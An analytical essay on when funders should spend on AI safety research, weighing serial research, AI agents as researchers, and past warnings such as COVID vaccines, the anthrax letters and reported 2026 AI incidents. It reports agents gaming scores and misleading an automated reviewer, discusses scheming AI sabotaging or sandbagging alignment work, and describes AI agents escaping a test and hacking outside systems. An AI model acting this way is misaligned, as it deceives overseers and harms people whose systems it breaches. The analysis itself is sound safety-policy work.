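Cook and Corlouer's model sets no minimum duration for research. They use "serial" in two ways, for a negative stock exponent (α) before the warning and for research with a positive one after it, and the first use affects one of their results. They compared an α of −0.5, which they labelled highly serial, with 0 and with 0.5, which they labelled highly parallelizable. In their results, a funder should spend faster at −0.5 and at 0.5 than at 0. They found this more surprising for serial research and planned to look into it later. The result may be right about fields where research keeps getting more expensive. But no piece of research in those runs has to wait for another, so the result doesn't show that a funder should start early because research is serial.

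A chain of research steps can be completely serial at any value of the stock exponent α, so α can't represent seriality. If ten steps are done one after another and each takes a month, α is 0. It would be positive if the later steps were shorter and negative if they were longer.

The spending exponent (η) is a better choice, because serial research is by definition research that extra people don't speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also separates the two exponents this way. In its formula for steady growth, the percentage improvement in technology for each 1% increase in research effort equals the response to effort divided by one minus the response to the existing stock. Seriality lowers the response to effort, which is the numerator, while easier or harder problems change the denominator.

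However, a constant η still implies that enough money can buy any speed. At an η of 0.05, doubling the research done in half a year takes about a million times the money, which no funder has. The equation even implies that a rich enough breeder could make the wheat grow twice as fast. A constant η also implies that money matters as little for the first few researchers as for the last few thousand.

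*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a more realistic possibility, which it credits to Trammell, that researchers take the most divisible tasks first. Each further group of researchers would then get tasks that divide less well, so η would fall as the field grows. Trammell's 2026 report goes further and puts a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. Adding people beyond that ceiling doesn't help until better tools and better coordination raise it. His example is a robot factory, which won't double its productivity within ten minutes no matter how many engineers arrive.

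Trammell thinks that in the past most fields ran short of people and money before they reached this ceiling. If so, historical data on research spending are weak evidence of where the ceiling is, and η could be 0.3 in ordinary times but 0 in a crowded late phase. He adds that researchers have barely studied the question. In one experiment he proposes, larger and larger groups of AI agents would work on the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Because the period is fixed, this could separate the effect of crowding from the effect of problems getting harder, which the US productivity data can't do.

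### A model with a minimum duration

A model of serial research could replace the single stock of research with a list of results, each with a minimum duration and the earlier results it depends on. The funder would then compare the minimum time needed to finish the longest remaining chain of dependent results with the time until AGI.

In such a model, early research can be decisive even if it doesn't make later research any faster. Suppose that success depends on the ten-month chain above and that the late phase lasts six months. A field that has finished three steps before the warning will get only to the ninth step and fail, whereas a field that has finished four will succeed. If every step already has all the people and equipment it can use, more money can't make up for the missing step. Cook and Corlouer's equation would show only a small difference between the two fields, because the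 extra step always enters it as just one more unit of early research.

The order in which a field does its research also matters. In Soares's example, a field could finish the 900 divisible person-years first or make progress on the long pieces. If it finished the divisible work, it would be 90% ready as measured by a single number for the research stock, even if it had too little time left to finish the long pieces. A funder who can choose should therefore start the longest chain first and leave work that divides well until later, when more people may be willing to do it.

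Nobody will know the length of the late phase in advance, so a shorter chain raises the chance of finishing. Cook and Corlouer's 90% interval for that length runs from one month to two years. If the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve with that interval, the chances are:

| Time the remaining chain needs | Chance that the late phase is long enough |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 5% |
| 12 months | 18% |
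| 6 months | 42% |
| 3 months | 69% |
| 1 month | 95% |

Shortening the chain from twelve months to six before the warning raises the chance of finishing from 18% to 42%. The table assumes that an unfinished chain has no value. If completing nine of the ten steps made AGI somewhat safer, the differences between the rows would be smaller, and a short late phase would be less disastrous.

After the warning, a funder can still improve the odds by relieving the people who work on the chain of other duties, testing several ideas for the same step at once, or buying equipment that makes a step faster. All of this may cost very little compared with the $200 million the funder spends on research in the earlier example. Once the people on the chain have everything they need that money can buy, the rest of the reserve can pay only for research off the chain.

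## Whether AI systems can supply the missing research labour

If AI systems can do the research, a shortage of human researchers matters much less. After a warning, a funder could rent computing power far more quickly than it could train researchers, and each additional chip would supply more research labour. This is a serious objection to the claim that money will matter little in the late phase.

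In 2022, Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that their model treats safety research as independent of what AI can do, although AI assistants might speed up that research. They didn't expect this omission to affect their results much. However, they advised users of the model to set the returns to late research high if they expect AI to advance gradually, with time to use highly capable tools.

The earlier formula for the spending exponent, η = ε/(1+ε), shows how high the returns could go, where ε measures how strongly the number of researchers responds to pay. If a funder can hire any number of AI researchers at a fixed price, ε is infinite and η is 1. Ten times the money would then buy ten times the research, compared with 12% more at Cook and Corlouer's η of 0.05. This assumes that AI researchers are as good as people, that the work can be divided among them without loss, and that they need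 nothing else that is scarce.

### Copies, speed and judgement

With more computing power, a funder can run more copies of an AI researcher, but extra copies don't have the same effect as a faster researcher or one with better judgement. In the nine-month project described earlier, a thousand extra copies of the person who analyses the measurements wouldn't save any time. An analyst who worked ten times as fast would cut the last step from two months to six days. An analyst with better judgement might notice that someone else's measurements already answer the question.

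Copies of an AI system are most useful for work that is easy to divide, such as testing a million chemical compounds, and even then each copy has to do a different part. Trammell points out that a factory with twice the workers, machines and materials can always make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the original discovery.

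An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) can finish a chain of dependent steps sooner than a person, even if it thinks no faster, because it can work around the clock. A step that takes a full-time expert half a year would take an equally quick agent about six weeks. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, reports OpenAI data in which researchers get 3.1 agent-workdays out of every eight-hour shift. One agent running for 24 hours would supply three, so long hours alone could account for nearly all of this. The figure measures how long agents work, not how much useful research they produce.

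Judgement is harder to buy. If no existing model can tell which research questions matter, renting more chips won't help.

### Research that a test can score

The best evidence that money could buy safety research comes from problems for which tests already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten faults in small language models, such as agreeing with users' false beliefs and revealing private information. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and Kirchner worked at Anthropic.

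Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then posted the result on a forum where the other agents could build on it. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

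The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods per fault, against about four human ideas, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is probably partly luck.

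A funder with a deadline might not care whether the contest was fair. If many cheap attempts beat a few expert ideas, the funder can buy the attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, the $200 million in the worked example would run about 11,400 agents continuously for half a year, excluding the cost of the chips they use to train other models. Heavier use can cost much more. Tunguz reports spending of up to $2.5 million a year on running agents, apparently for a single researcher. At that rate, the same budget would pay for agents for only 160 researchers over the same period.

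It is unclear how much 11,400 agents would add to what five can do. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents working on the same fault mostly chose the same kind of method. When the fault was agreeing with false beliefs, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on better answers it had produced itself. More such agents might mostly produce variations on one idea.

The agents also seemed to do better when they could learn from each other's results. Without the forum, the improvement on one fault fell from 23.3% of what was possible to 17.1%. Agents have to wait for a result before they can learn from it, so longer tests slow the search. If each model takes half an hour to train, five agents can train 150 in 15 hours. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only when a model works for days at a time. If each test took three days, the same search would take 90 days, half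 of a six-month late phase. A funder could run all 150 tests at once, but then no attempt could build on another.

When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the improvement fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, as we would expect if existing research makes new research easier. This is only weak evidence about the stock exponent, because each figure comes from a single run. The two starting figures, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about the size of the forum's apparent effect.

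Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a researcher's idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction, and found no clear difference in how well the two groups did. A shortage of experienced people to direct the work might therefore not matter for these problems. But people had already decided which faults were worth correcting and how to measure them. After a warning about a new kind of danger, there may not yet be a test for it.

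### Research that no test can score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied problems without a ready-made score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question per agent. The questions were about the personalities that language models adopt, and how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can detect that new data differ from the old. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

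The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Among the researchers' collaborators, nine of the 11 who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the basic design of the research, the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

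More money wouldn't have helped these two runs. One agent used just over a third of its budget for running the model and the other about 40%, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use the rest. A funder could instead pay for a hundred separate attempts, but they might all fail for the same reasons. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same weaknesses.

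Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

If agents can do the engineering but lack judgement, they could raise the level of output without making it respond much to extra money. Suppose a project takes an expert ten weeks, seven for engineering and three for deciding what to test and what the results mean. If agents take over all the engineering, the expert can direct 3.3 times as many projects. Beyond that point, more agents add nothing, because each project has to wait for the expert. (This is Amdahl's law again, applied to an expert's time.)

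This resembles the earlier case where k is 3 and η is very low, in which a small reserve is enough. Cook and Corlouer's advice to set the returns high doesn't suit the present case, because a high η also implies that each increase in spending will keep adding a lot of research.

### What AI researchers would still need

AI systems with excellent research judgement would still need chips for their experiments. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, ten thousand agents will get no more results than ten agents would, although they may choose better experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. It also reports that an attempt to measure how well research labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

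A funder could buy more chips, but it would be competing with other buyers. The paper cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, or 1.8 in half a year. If demand rose faster than that after a warning, much of the extra spending would go into higher chip prices, just as much of the extra spending on scientists goes into higher pay.

These bottlenecks may turn out to be mild. In a note published by METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, two of the researchers behind the paper write that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration in AI progress.

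The paper includes a rough calculation of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of AI's general abilities. Sustained acceleration would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest about 9%, though the figure seems to be rising. Even at a constant 9%, a gain of ten points would multiply productivity by about 2.4. So AI could make research much more productive well before its progress became self-sustaining.

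Faster AI research would also bring the danger closer. If agents tripled the amount of safety research done each month but shortened the late phase from six months to one, the field would get only about half as much done in that phase. Safety research might also speed up less than other AI research. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than AI's abilities, because researchers can get feedback on abilities more easily.

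### Checking the results

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the main reason to automate alignment research is that it has to keep pace with the research that makes AI more capable. In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he argues that making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe could take a huge amount of work. If AI systems do the capabilities research while the safety research is left to humans, who are slow and scarce, the humans will probably run out of time.

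He therefore proposes that people first build AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, rather than work out how to build a safe superintelligence themselves. This can't be harder than the full problem, because a safe superintelligence could do the research too. He thinks it is probably much easier. These systems would then help solve the rest of the problem, working faster and in larger numbers than people could.

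AI systems can supply the missing labour only if people can tell good alignment research from bad. Carlsmith thinks this will be easiest where a number measures success, as in Chen and colleagues' study. He is also fairly optimistic about research that makes testable predictions, because science has a good record of settling questions this way. He worries most about conceptual research, such as deciding whether a safety plan has overlooked some way for AI to go wrong. People can only think and argue about such questions, and in philosophy and politics they often disagree for a very long time.

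He proposes automating the experimental work first. Huge numbers of automated researchers could then improve the methods for checking conceptual work, for example by developing better tools for looking inside AI models. This seems sensible, but the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to write were experimental, so the first step may be further away than the success on scored tests suggests.

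Having more AI agents do research won't make up for poor checking. Suppose agents propose 1,000 solutions to a safety problem and ten of them work. Reviewers accept all ten, but they also miss the flaws in 5% of the rest and accept about 50 bad solutions, so only about one in six accepted solutions works. Ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many solutions of both kinds, and the proportion would stay the same. If better checking cut the share of missed flaws to 0.5%, about two-thirds of the accepted solutions would work.

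AI reviewers might do some of the checking. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers noticed many of the problems that human experts later raised. However, both papers in the study were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that mistakes could go unnoticed even if the AI systems doing the research never sabotage anything. Alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and both people and AI may miss systematic errors in them. This could be worse than finding no solution, because a developer who wrongly believes that a system is safe may release it instead of holding it back.

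### Trusting the researchers

Checking becomes harder if the AI systems doing the research have goals of their own. Carlsmith discusses "scheming" AI, which roughly means AI that seeks power for itself while appearing to cooperate. Such a system might deliberately put errors into alignment research or do worse work than it could. We usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is at least trying to do good research, but such evidence may be harder to find for an AI.

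Carlsmith thinks current models are quite unlikely to be scheming. If later models scheme, he suggests using AI systems that have no long-term goals, finding ways to detect or prevent scheming, or accepting only work that people can check very thoroughly. He considers the last option dangerous and, at best, temporary.

Some of Chen and colleagues' agents broke the rules in simpler ways. An automated monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation gave it a better score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the monitor may have missed some cases. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, as Chen and colleagues note, so more determined ones could be much harder to catch.

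Carlsmith also expects more practical problems. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent research for AI to learn from and few experts to give it feedback. Preparing AI for a particular kind of research also takes a lot of tedious work. A funder who started this work after the warning could use up much of the late phase before the agents produced anything reliable. Earlier work on tests and methods of checking could therefore make late spending on computing power far more productive.

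### If the warning leads to restrictions

A warning might also lead developers or governments to restrict the AI systems that would do the research. If the warning is an accident in which AI agents escape human control, other agents of the same kind may be too risky to use just when a funder wants to deploy thousands of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI substantially even if it becomes technically able to improve itself.

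The abilities that would make AI useful to a safety funder are also a reason for concern. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. It warns that people may be more likely to lose control of AI if it becomes fully able to build its own successors.

Restrictions wouldn't necessarily leave the field worse off, because they might also delay AGI. In the worked example, the same $200 million produces 3.8 times as much research over two years as over half a year. So if agents would have tripled research during a six-month late phase, restrictions that took them away but extended the phase to two years would leave the field slightly better off. Carlsmith also thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable even if automation succeeded, because doing safety research frantically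 while AI is improving very fast is dangerous.

The restrictions might instead apply only to outsiders. A laboratory could keep using its best model for its own safety research but refuse to rent it to anyone else. AI labour would then increase research output in the late phase, but a donor's money would add little, because the laboratory would control access to both the AI systems doing the research and the system they need to study.

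Older models might remain available if only the newest ones seemed dangerous. In an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on a test of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The search for training data had optimized for that same test, so the score probably overstates how safe the model had become, but the weaker model had still done useful safety work on the stronger one.

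Funders could also keep copies of models that developers have published for anyone to run. Developers could not withdraw these copies after a warning, and a funder with its own chips could run many of them. How much research this produced would depend on whether models of that generation had good enough judgement, or enough human experts were free to direct them.

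## What happened to research after real warnings

Studies of scientists' pay cover ordinary years, and experiments with AI agents can only suggest what research would be like after a warning. Three emergencies provide more direct evidence: the anthrax spores mailed to people in the United States in 2001, the coronavirus pandemic of 2020, and the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies' computers.

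For each case, we can ask what the field already knew, what money or labour arrived, how quickly results followed, who produced them, and which steps nobody could shorten. None of the three cases matches Cook and Corlouer's alarm, after which the funder knows when the danger will come. The coronavirus was already spreading when most of the research on it began, and neither the letters nor the AI incidents showed when something worse might happen.

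### How COVID-19 vaccines arrived within about a year

Vaccine designers had a head start in 2020 because researchers had already studied two related viruses, SARS and MERS. Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the spike in the shape it has before entry. MERS researchers had found that two small changes to the protein hold it in that shape. *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* calls the stabilized protein instrumental in producing a strong immune response, and both the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines used it.

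Researchers also had a way to deliver the protein. Both vaccines contain mRNA, a molecule that carries the instructions for making the spike, so the recipient's own cells produce it. Interest in mRNA vaccines had revived over the previous two decades, but none had reached the market by March 2020. A review from that month, *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*, suggests that setting quality standards and evaluating safety might therefore take longer.

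The first human trials of mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 began within a couple of months of the release of the virus's genome. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes that developing a vaccine with standard approaches usually takes several years. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines received emergency authorization about a year after the genome's release, and in their final trials they reduced cases by 95% and 94.1%, respectively.

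Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of the genome's release, so nearly all of the year before authorization was spent on later steps. Knowing enough to design the vaccine overnight would have brought authorization only a few days sooner, but if scientists had known much less, they could have spent years on the design before testing anything. Earlier research was valuable mainly because it had already completed a long stretch of the work that had to come before testing.

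Nobody knows how long that stretch was. *Advanced Vaccine Design Strategies against SARS-CoV-2 and Emerging Variants* also credits experience with SARS, MERS and influenza with reducing trial and error, but the size of that reduction is hard to estimate from a single success. Generous funding, quick regulators and a disease common enough to test a vaccine against may have saved time too. The case is good evidence that the stock exponent (α) was positive for this problem, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how large α was.

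### Which steps money could shorten

How long testing took depended partly on the number of volunteers. Suppose researchers can't judge a vaccine until 150 people in the trial have fallen ill, and 1% of unvaccinated volunteers fall ill each month. Ignoring the few cases among vaccinated people, this takes about three months with 5,000 people in the unvaccinated group and one month with 15,000. A funder who can pay for the larger trial saves about two months.

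Other steps take the same time for thirty volunteers as for thirty thousand. If people need two doses three weeks apart, nobody is fully vaccinated until three weeks after the first dose, and immunity takes some time to develop after that. A side effect that appears after two months will not appear sooner in a larger trial, although a larger trial is more likely to reveal rare side effects.

A developer can also save time by starting a step before the previous one has finished. In March 2020 Moderna was testing its vaccine on animals while producing batches for human trials. A funder can help developers overlap more steps by paying for mass production before the trial results arrive. If a trial takes six months and production takes four, doing them together takes six months instead of ten. But the funder loses the cost of production whenever a vaccine fails. If half of all vaccines fail,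 each successful one costs twice as much to produce, on average.

This is the same kind of guessing that could shorten the ten-step project in the earlier example, but it takes far fewer guesses. The vaccine either works or doesn't, and the factory is useful only if it does. Guessing is cheap enough here to be worth the money.

Developers also tried several designs at once. Fudan University and its partners, for example, were working on one mRNA vaccine that produced the spike protein or a part of it and another that produced particles resembling the whole virus. This fits Nelson's argument for parallel projects. Nobody knew in March 2020 which design would work best, and a delay would be far worse than a failed prototype.

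Money mattered a good deal for the vaccines, although much of it paid for larger trials, production and insurance against failure rather than for ideas. Counting only new ideas as research could therefore understate how much the money helped people waiting for a vaccine.

### Hundreds of trials and few answers

The search for treatments went much less well. According to *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers had planned, started or completed 689 trials by 9 April 2020, 607 of which tested treatments. They hoped to enrol 396,366 people in total, but half of the trials had room for 120 people or fewer, and 110 tested the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on its own.

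Small trials can easily miss a useful drug. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of deaths, reducing the death rate from 20% to 15%. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* reports that a trial needs 906 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. With 60 patients in each group, the chance is about 11% by the usual standard of evidence.

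Later counts also found that many COVID-19 treatment trials were too small. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, a 2024 review, describes a study by Sacks and colleagues of 200 randomized US treatment trials. Even the larger, more advanced trials had less than a 25% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that prevented a fifth of deaths. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* found that, if 2% of patients would otherwise have died, only three of the trials that measured deaths as their main result were large enough to detect even a halving of the death rate.

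There were enough patients for larger trials. Of the 689 trials, 525 were for people in hospital, and these planned to enrol 155,571 patients in total. The same patients could have filled about 86 trials with 906 patients in each group, and each trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the drug in the example. If only 10% of untreated patients died, the trials would have to be larger, but there would still be enough patients for about 38. This assumes that hospitals could find the patients they planned to enrol, and many could not have done so.

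The waste came partly from duplication. Researchers planned eleven trials of more than 5,000 people each, and 169 smaller trials tested the same treatments or preventive measures. Repeating an experiment isn't always wasteful, because researchers can combine small trials afterwards. Fifteen trials with 120 patients each contain about as many people as one good trial. But the results are much easier to combine if everyone measures the same outcomes, and researchers agreed on standard outcomes too late for many of the early trials.

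This case supports one of Cook and Corlouer's reasons for pessimism, that panic and poor coordination can waste effort. It mainly concerns the level of output, k, rather than the effect of extra money, η. A funder who doubled the number of tiny trials could still double the number of patients studied, and comparable trials would be more useful together. Better coordination would also have produced more from the original money.

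Hospitals could have done much of that coordination before the pandemic. Without knowing which virus would come, they could have agreed on which outcomes to measure, how to choose patients and how to share results. The field's research stock was mostly missing this kind of organization, which belongs to the stock in Cook and Corlouer's sense because they count tools as well as findings.

The delay would have mattered even more if the world had had only half a year to respond. By 6 July 2020, about six months into the pandemic, researchers had completed just 35 of the 689 trials, with a total of 3,071 participants, less than 1% of the number planned. The first mRNA vaccine authorization was still several months away, so the research that transformed the second year of the pandemic would have come too late.

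### After the anthrax letters

*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that the anthrax letters of 2001 caused 22 cases of anthrax and five deaths. Congress responded with two laws that restricted access to "select agents", the dangerous organisms and toxins on a list that had existed since the 1990s. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people from possessing them, including most citizens of some countries and anyone with a serious criminal record. The second law, in June 2002, required laboratories to register, submit their workers' names and fingerprints for checks, and follow new security rules.

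Funding rose at the same time. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* reports that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had $270 million for bioterrorism research in the 2002 financial year and at least $1.5 billion in 2003, about a sixfold increase. The rise was steeper when measured from before the attacks. In *A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines*, Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute, puts biodefence spending at $50 million to $75 million in 2000 and 2001, compared with $1.7 billion in the 2003 budget.

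Some scientists worried that the field would waste the money. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Stanford, complained to The Scientist that "there's really been no coordination."

Several years later, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked at what had happened to research on anthrax and Ebola. They divided the number of papers by US research funding, and did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that was not on the list. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), from an infectious-disease centre in Minnesota, gives their figures:

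| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (no special rules) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The third row shows that *Klebsiella* research also became more expensive, so something besides the new laws was raising costs. If it affected all three organisms equally, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

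It is tempting to blame the rest on the rules. However, a rapid increase in funding would also raise the cost per paper if extra money yields diminishing returns. When spending grows by a factor of m, output grows by m^η, so the cost per paper grows by:

m / m^η = m^(1−η)

If η is 0.3, Cook and Corlouer's value for ordinary times, a sixfold increase in funding makes each paper 3.5 times as expensive. That would account for nearly all of the 3.7-fold increase in the cost of an anthrax paper, even if the new laws had no effect. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the funding, because that field had neither the new rules nor the sudden increase in biodefence money.

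The next table shows the spending exponents that would explain the 3.7-fold increase under different assumptions:

| Effect of the rules on cost per paper | η if funding rose sixfold | η if funding rose 27-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| They doubled it | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| They explain the whole increase | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the adjustment for *Klebsiella*, the first row changes to 0.03 and 0.47. Only the first of these is close to Cook and Corlouer's late-phase value of 0.05. The funding figures also cover biodefence as a whole, and funding for anthrax alone could have grown more or less. So we can learn little about the true exponent from these data.

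The delay between funding and publication creates another problem. Suppose papers appear three years after the grant that paid for them. If yearly funding suddenly rises sixfold, papers per dollar will fall to a sixth for three years, even if every grant is as productive as before. CIDRAP notes that the team couldn't match funding to particular papers, so some of the apparent loss may be work that hadn't yet been published.

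The same laws covered anthrax and Ebola, yet the cost per paper rose much more for anthrax. Perhaps anthrax received more of the new money because it had been in the letters. Or the new rules may have changed less for Ebola laboratories, which already needed the highest level of physical protection. Both explanations are plausible, and a funder would draw opposite conclusions from them about what to fix.

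### What the security rules did to the work

Interviews provide more direct evidence about the rules. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told Grant (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that some scientists said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Others said they had spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. Researchers had to record a sample's precise volume even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory.

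These complaints come from people who disliked the rules, and may exaggerate the loss. Rules can also delay research as well as make it more expensive. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, said she got clearance to enter its most secure rooms in about a month in 1998. By 2010, by her account, a new worker needed six to nine months to get access only to a less secure laboratory for training. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany.

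In Cook and Corlouer's half-year late phase, a scientist who needs six to nine months of background checks couldn't start work before the deadline, however high her salary. If the late phase lasted two years, she could work for 15 to 18 months of it. Funders can't easily use money to shorten the checks, but they can ask people to complete them before a warning.

Dias and colleagues found that more organizations took part in the research after the new rules than before, although they had expected work to become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions. They also found that the number of papers per year rose, more people published, and new authors arrived faster. By the end of 2012, according to Morse, the select-agent programme covered more than 400 facilities and more than 13,000 people.

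This counts against the idea that strict security must leave only a handful of researchers. The government checked people one by one without setting a small limit on how many could pass, whereas the AI company in the earlier example admitted only twelve.

Many of the new researchers didn't stay. Dias and colleagues found that authors entered and left anthrax and Ebola research at a higher rate after 2002, but found no such change in *Klebsiella* research. A field that loses people soon after they have learned the subject loses much of the familiarity its funding paid for. A funder who wants to be ready for a second warning may therefore do better with steady support than with one large increase followed by cuts.

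The number of papers is a poor measure of whether the country became safer. Ten papers on how anthrax behaves in soil would add more to the count than one good vaccine. The count could also understate the value of the new money if laboratories spent it on stockpiles or buildings that would be useful in an attack. A real test of the country's safety would require another attack.

### The AI incidents of 2026

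The warnings in AI were incidents caused by AI systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

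These incidents made the danger more concrete, but they didn't show when AGI or a worse accident would come. At most, they should have made people think that one could happen sooner. The companies couldn't know whether they were in a late phase of six months or six years, so they had to decide how much ordinary work to interrupt without knowing for how long.

OpenAI first responded by stopping some of its research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held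 back its largest planned run for longer.

OpenAI's reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" in a briefing reported by Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He wanted to improve protection at OpenAI and prepare for similar developments elsewhere, which a pause at one company wouldn't prevent.

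The restrictions affected safety research too. In mid-August OpenAI still had to move a significant number of workloads to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment work first. So the warning interrupted some of the research that it made more urgent. Enough qualified people could do much of the moving and checking in parallel.

The pause could still have been worth it. If it delayed AGI by two weeks, a half-year late phase would last 28 weeks instead of 26. In the earlier worked example, this would increase late research by about 7%, more than half the gain from ten times the money. But the late phase lasts longer only if other developers don't reach AGI first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for a verifiable way for the whole industry to pace development, which would reduce this problem.

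### Moving 150 engineers

Anthropic made its largest change before the July incidents. In early April it decided that its systems were becoming exposed to attack faster than it was improving their defences. One reason was that its new model, Mythos, was capable enough for well-resourced attackers to want to steal it. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

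This was a large number of people by the standards of AI safety. By the earlier calculation, the field's whole research budget in 2022 would have paid for at most 225 researchers. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's engineers were securing computers, not necessarily doing research. But it shows that a company can find many useful people within weeks when the work resembles what they already do.

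These engineers already knew Anthropic's systems and were presumably allowed to work on them. A donor who hired 150 equally good engineers elsewhere would have had neither advantage. This supports Cook and Corlouer's view that people inside the laboratory will do much of the work, but not their view that only a handful will be able to help. It also suggests that the most valuable resource in a late phase may be staff a company is willing to move off product work.

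The effort didn't prevent the July incidents. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations, and the three incidents it reported on 30 July happened in an outside organization's test environment. Somebody had left an internet connection open there, although the model had been told there was none. More engineers working on Anthropic's own servers would not have closed that connection. Anthropic learned from the incidents where to look, which fits the argument that research can become better directed after a warning.

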